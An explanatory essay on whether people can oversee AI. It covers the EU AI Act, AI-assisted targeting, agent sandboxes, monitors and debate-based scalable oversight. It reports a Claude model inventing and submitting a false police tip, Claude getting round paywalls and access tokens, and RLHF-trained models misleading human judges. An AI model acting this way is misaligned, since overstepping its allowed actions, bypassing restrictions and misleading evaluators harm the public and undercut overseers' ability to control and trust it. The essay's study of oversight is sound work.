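The results depended on which partner was better alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and an AI 73 per cent, while together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time and an AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. People who knew more about birds than the AI did could tell when to overrule it. Those judging the reviews were only slightly better than chance, so they often overruled the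 AI when it was right. Human-AI pairs tended to do better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between given answers.

A supervisor who slightly lowers a system's overall accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent its few disastrous mistakes, which most of these experiments don't count separately. But the results partly answer Bainbridge's question about whose decision should prevail. A supervisor improves on a machine's decisions only when they have information the machine lacks or can check its answers another way.

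### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI, such as systems that sort job applications or assess borrowers. Under Article 14, the companies that make these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
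- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, a date some 2026 papers still give, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

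Article 14 requires overseers to understand what the system can do, where it fails and what its output means, roughly as a driver understands a car. It does not require them to be able to explain how the system works inside. Liu and Xu (2025) set a higher standard in *Human-controllable AI*, arguing that people have meaningful control only if they understand how the AI makes its decisions and can correct it effectively. For many current systems, nobody can fully meet that standard, and the experiments on explanations give little reason to think that meeting it would help people catch mistakes.

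The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest. Mackworth's volunteers did no better when he urged them to concentrate, and the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their training. Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds less if both people have already seen the computer's answer, since they may then make the same mistake.

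### Oversight that exists only on paper

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that many rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of overseers with the evidence on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the role. He argues that the rules nevertheless make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable because a person makes the final decision. They also shift responsibility from the agency that bought the algorithm and the company that made it to a clerk who could not have been expected to catch its mistakes.

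Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would prevent agencies from using oversight as an excuse, but it could also delay algorithms that make fewer mistakes than the officials they would assist. An agency that rejects a flawed algorithm still has to make the decisions, and often nobody has measured how well its staff make them.

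Researchers who want to keep human oversight accept much of this criticism. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, acknowledge that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, and that in some settings people may be unable to provide oversight at all. They try to specify what makes oversight effective. Overseers need timely information, and must be able to notice signs of trouble and interpret them correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical way to intervene. An organisation can check each of these conditions. For example, if it expects a reviewer to approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has less than a minute for each, whatever their formal authority.

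Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among people who work on different time scales. A radiologist can correct one patient's report, while a developer looks for changes in the system's accuracy over many weeks and a compliance officer can order retraining. Some failures, such as unfair treatment of a group, may be visible only across many cases. But dividing the work can create gaps. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

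Xie and Cullen (2025) argue in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that current rules assume people can already oversee automatic systems and provide no way to train them. They propose teaching oversight at every level of education, but have not yet shown that this would make people better at catching a machine's mistakes. The evidence on vigilance and skill suggests more specific measures: regular breaks, regular practice without the machine, and prompt feedback on what the overseer missed.

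Organisations can measure how well oversight works by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the overseers catch. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The practice also gives screeners more to find and immediate feedback, which both help people stay alert. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it, so organisations need to tell overseers about the planted errors and reveal each one promptly.

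Such a test would provide the evidence for Green's proposed review. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, an agency has good reason to rely on them, at least for errors of that kind. If they catch 20, the agency could give them more time or better evidence and test them again. If they still catch 20, the agency should judge the algorithm as if nobody were checking it.

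## Can people oversee AI systems that work faster than they can follow?

In most of those studies, a machine gave a person one answer at a time. The newest AI systems are agents, which carry out a whole task over many steps, using web browsers and other programs. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A supervisor may have to judge thousands of steps, taken faster than anyone can read them, in a subject where the agent has more expertise.

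### More work than people can check

Software companies met this problem early, because programmers normally review one another's changes before adding them to a product. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98 per cent more changes, but reviews took 91 per cent longer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) said that the company's engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier and that review had become a bottleneck. Only 16 per cent of changes had been getting substantive comments. Both companies had a product to sell, but both reported that review was struggling to keep up with the extra code.

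People who are short of time check less, even when they have doubts. In a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96 per cent of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

Automatic tests can do some of the checking. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the projects' tests. They would have rejected about half. The same maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so human review is imperfect too, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones write better code. But a test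 checks only what its author thought of, and it seldom covers whether the next programmer will be able to understand the change.

Something similar is happening in science. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. For example, if a laboratory can run only ten experiments a month, its backlog will grow faster when AI raises its supply of ideas from twelve a month to forty.

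These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of ideas does no harm if they can pick out the best ones. Part of the bottleneck is also unrelated to understanding. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with laboratory work, since having more ideas for experiments doesn't make cells grow faster. But the scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output, which does depend on how fast people can understand it.

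Scientists seem to save their attention for harder requests when they use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but the messages can't show whether scientists checked the answers to the other two-thirds in some other way or used them unchecked.

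### A thousand targets in a day

A programmer who finds a bad change can usually remove it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The pace of the strikes doesn't prove that nobody reviewed them properly. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have 86 seconds for each, but a team could spend much longer. Half an hour for each target comes to 500 hours of work, which about 63 people could finish in a day by working eight hours each. A large military could easily provide that many reviewers.

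The length of a review doesn't prove whether anybody checked the target properly. Officers could have examined many of the targets in the months before the war, in which case a minute might have been enough to confirm that nothing had changed. Or reviewers could have spent half an hour reading a file the system had put together and missed an error because the file itself was wrong.

What reviewers check matters as much as how long they take. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, more time would have helped only if they had used it to check something other than the target's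 sex.

To find out whether a review was real, an investigator would need to know what information reviewers had besides the system's own, whether they could delay a strike, and how many targets they rejected. The number of rejections is ambiguous on its own, because a reviewer who approves every target may be careless or may have an accurate list. Planting known errors among the targets in an exercise would help to distinguish the two cases.

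One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek says press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

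Nobody has publicly established whether AI selected the school, or what information the people who approved the strike had. If outdated intelligence was the cause, a reviewer could have studied the same records without finding anything wrong, even with plenty of time. A recent photograph, or someone who took the warnings seriously, would have helped more than extra time. Amodei's statement that a human decides doesn't settle much, because it leaves open what that human knew.

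### A tip that nobody read

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing someone who matched the description. The model had invented the sighting, and the web page did not contain a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

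The model was doing an automated exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. Whoever wrote the instructions probably did not anticipate a form like this one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

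The tip did little harm, because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police have not explained why it went to spam. Anthropic did not design the spam filter and could not have counted on it.

Oversight failed here because nobody read the tip. Anyone who had read it would have seen at once what was wrong, so the system's complexity was not the cause. The amount of material helps to explain why it went unread. In a separate search for models that had reached the internet by mistake, Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading them at a minute each would take 4,000 people a year of full-time work. Only software can do the first reading of so many records, so people see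 what the software has been set to look for.

### Can anyone follow an agent as it works?

The legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is hard for people to supervise agents while they are running if the agents work at superhuman speed and scale, deal with other agents and reason in ways that people only partly understand.

They also think the usual emergency tools may fail. An automatic kill switch shuts a system down under conditions that somebody has to specify beforehand, but an agent in a new situation may do something nobody thought of. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but the agent may already have taken an irreversible step, such as sending money or publishing a secret. In their view, the oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act naively assume that people can read an agent's behaviour as it happens and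 halt or undo it. They add that the Act does not clearly oblige organisations that use high-risk systems to put complex oversight arrangements into practice.

Their opening example, however, shows that an agent can fail repeatedly without much danger. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and lost money. A later version did much better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The mistakes added up over weeks, and no single sale would have alarmed a supervisor. But the people in charge could count the money without following every sale, and the business was too small for its losses to matter.

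Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the wider worry as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

gap = what AI systems can do − people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them

If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that people have lost control, because existing safeguards may still have spare capacity. In practice, people need to recognise a dangerous process and act while acting still helps. An organisation can test this for a particular agent by comparing how long it takes to notice a mistake with how long the mistake can still be corrected. The false tip took 72 days to notice. If the police had acted on it, there might have been a few hours to correct it.

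### Limiting what an agent may do

Many engineers accept that nobody can watch every step an agent takes, but don't think anyone needs to. They would limit what the agent can do, make as many of its actions as possible reversible, and reserve human attention for the few with serious consequences. Companies treat new employees similarly. A new employee may draft letters freely but need approval to spend more than £500.

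This can save a great deal of attention. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its service were irreversible. An AI did the sorting, so the figure is rough. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to consider each one:

| | Actions to review each day | Reviewers needed, working eight hours |
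|---|---|---|
| One agent, every action | 10,000 | 63 |
| One agent, irreversible actions only | 80 | half of one person's time |
| A hundred agents, every action | 1,000,000 | 6,250 |
| A hundred agents, irreversible actions only | 8,000 | 50 |

People cannot review every action the agents take, but one person working half-time can review the irreversible ones. This cuts the work by a fixed fraction, so an organisation that keeps adding agents will run out of reviewers again unless it also narrows what the agents may do.

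People can't oversee an AI agent well if it asks for their permission too often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its programming agent approved 93 per cent of its requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but a person who approves so many may stop reading them, which is how automation bias begins. An alternative is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can change some files and reach only approved websites. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic found that sandboxing cut the number of requests by 84 per cent in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no damage outside the sandbox.

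A barrier is also more dependable than an instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude looked for another way to finish the task when it should have stopped. An agent that treats obstacles as problems to solve needs limits it cannot bypass. After finding these cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. If that rule had been in place in July, the false tip could not have been sent out.

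Limits of this kind also address part of Gardhouse and colleagues' objection to kill switches. Someone who caps an agent at ten outgoing messages an hour doesn't have to foresee what further messages would contain, so the cap works even against failures nobody has imagined, as the five-second pause did in the flash crash. But it works by making the agent slower and less useful, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can be so burdensome that it removes the reason for using an agent. An agent without internet access, for example, can't book a flight. Companies under pressure from competitors will be tempted to loosen the limits, and usually nothing bad will happen when they do.

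Deciding which actions are reversible is also difficult. Programmers can undo a single change to a program in seconds. But if an agent makes 200 changes a day for a year, later changes depend on earlier ones, and eventually nobody can remove the early ones without breaking the rest. The company is then committed to a program that no employee designed, even though each change was reversible when it was made. Reviewing only the consequential choices doesn't prevent this, because each change is too small to qualify for review.

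### Using AI to judge AI

If people can't read everything an AI produces, another AI can read it for them and point out what deserves their attention, as companies already have it do. After Anthropic introduced its AI code reviewer, the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, and its engineers marked less than 1 per cent of the reviewer's findings as wrong. This suggests the comments were worth reading, but it doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed, because the engineers were marking only the faults it reported.

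Researchers have tested whether hearing a debate lets people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two copies of an AI model argue for different answers to a question about a short story that the human judges had not read. The judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question. In a similar experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), judges were right 84 per cent of the time when they heard both sides, and 74 per cent when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

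Debaters could quote from the story, and a simple program confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges did not have to rely on the debaters' word alone. A debater on the wrong side could still quote selectively, but its opponent could quote what it had left out.

Debate helps less when the judge already has the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges. Debates improved the judges' answers when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. Results were mixed on other problems, such as mathematics, where the judges had the same information but less skill. Supervisors of advanced AI will often be in that second position, able to see all the code but not skilled enough to find what is wrong with it.

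*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system grows. The researchers had AI models of different strengths play games in which a weaker overseer tries to catch a stronger opponent, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which people trust a slightly stronger AI, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. With a gap of about 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91 per cent, the calculated success rate was 52 per cent in debates but only 10 per cent when the task was to find a flaw hidden in code. These calculations come from simple games, and real overseers can also use tests and sandboxes. But they give little reason to expect a chain of overseers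 to work merely because each one is only slightly weaker than the system it supervises.

How an AI assistant presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues asked people to check factual claims with an assistant's help. People relied on the assistant too much when it gave its verdict and an explanation. They did better when it showed only the evidence it had found, perhaps because they had to make up their own minds.

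One objection to using a second AI to check the first is that people who can't judge the first AI's work may not be able to judge the second's opinion of it either. Adding a third AI would raise the same problem. The second opinion may also be less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared many models on the same test questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. On questions with four options, chance alone would produce about a third. Models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistakes, as people can when they study the same faulty textbook.

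Relying on human approval is not safe either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied a common training method in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. After this training, the model's answers were correct no more often than before, but people judging them under time pressure accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. A helper trained this way might get better at reassuring its supervisors without getting better at finding faults.

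The objection is weaker when the helper gives people evidence they can check for themselves, rather than only an opinion. If an AI reviewer reports that a program fails when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, a programmer can type in such a name and watch it fail. The programmer doesn't have to trust the reviewer, just as a mathematician doesn't have to trust the source of a machine-checked proof. But a report that the helper found nothing wrong comes with no such evidence. To judge how reliable that report is, people have to measure how often the helper misses faults they already know about.

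Anthropic has published an error rate for a system that decides which actions its programming agent can take without asking a person. The system let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. A user who approves nearly everything would let through far more, but 17 per cent is still far too many for an agent that can move money. The test also covered only the kinds of mistakes that people had already noticed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, so a measurement made on one model may not hold for the next.

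Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an arrangement that requires less of the helper. An automatic monitor blocks an action it finds suspicious, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the agent has stopped, the person can investigate at human speed. A false alarm only loses some work, so the company can set the monitor to be cautious. That makes sense in a test, but ending the task may be unsafe if the agent is running a hospital's ventilation.

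### Which decisions to hand over

Some people would rather let AI decide than put this much effort into supervising it. In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much it should decide. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

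Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

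There is a reasonable case for letting machines make some life-critical decisions. If an automatic system brakes sooner and more reliably than a driver, letting the driver overrule it will lead to more deaths. The experiments on people working with AI also support this, since people who are less capable than the AI at a task tend to make its decisions worse when they step in. Anyone who insists that a human make every decision has to accept these losses or show that human control prevents larger ones.

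Amodei's distinction works well for a car, because the passenger still chooses where to go. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the passenger gives up operational control and keeps strategic control. The distinction is much less clear for an AI that decides which patients get a hospital's last intensive-care beds. That decision involves predicting who would survive, a task an AI might well do better than a doctor. But it also involves weighing a young patient's small chance of survival against an old patient's larger one, and whoever decides how to weigh them is governing. If the hospital leaves that choice to the AI because the results have been good, it has handed over a decision about goals without formally choosing to.

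Wang and Altman's position has a similar weakness, because "humans in charge" could describe either a minister who sets the policy and can reverse it or one who signs 300 recommendations a day that no one in the ministry could have written. Their companies, too, sell agents that appeal to customers mainly because nobody has to watch them.

A ministry could also delegate only the powers it could take back. To take one back, it would need a record of what the AI had decided, some other way of doing the work, and staff who still knew how to do it. The staff's skills are the easiest of these to lose, because a ministry that is happy with its AI has little reason to keep paying people to practise. It could test those skills by switching the AI off for a week each year and seeing what its staff could still decide.
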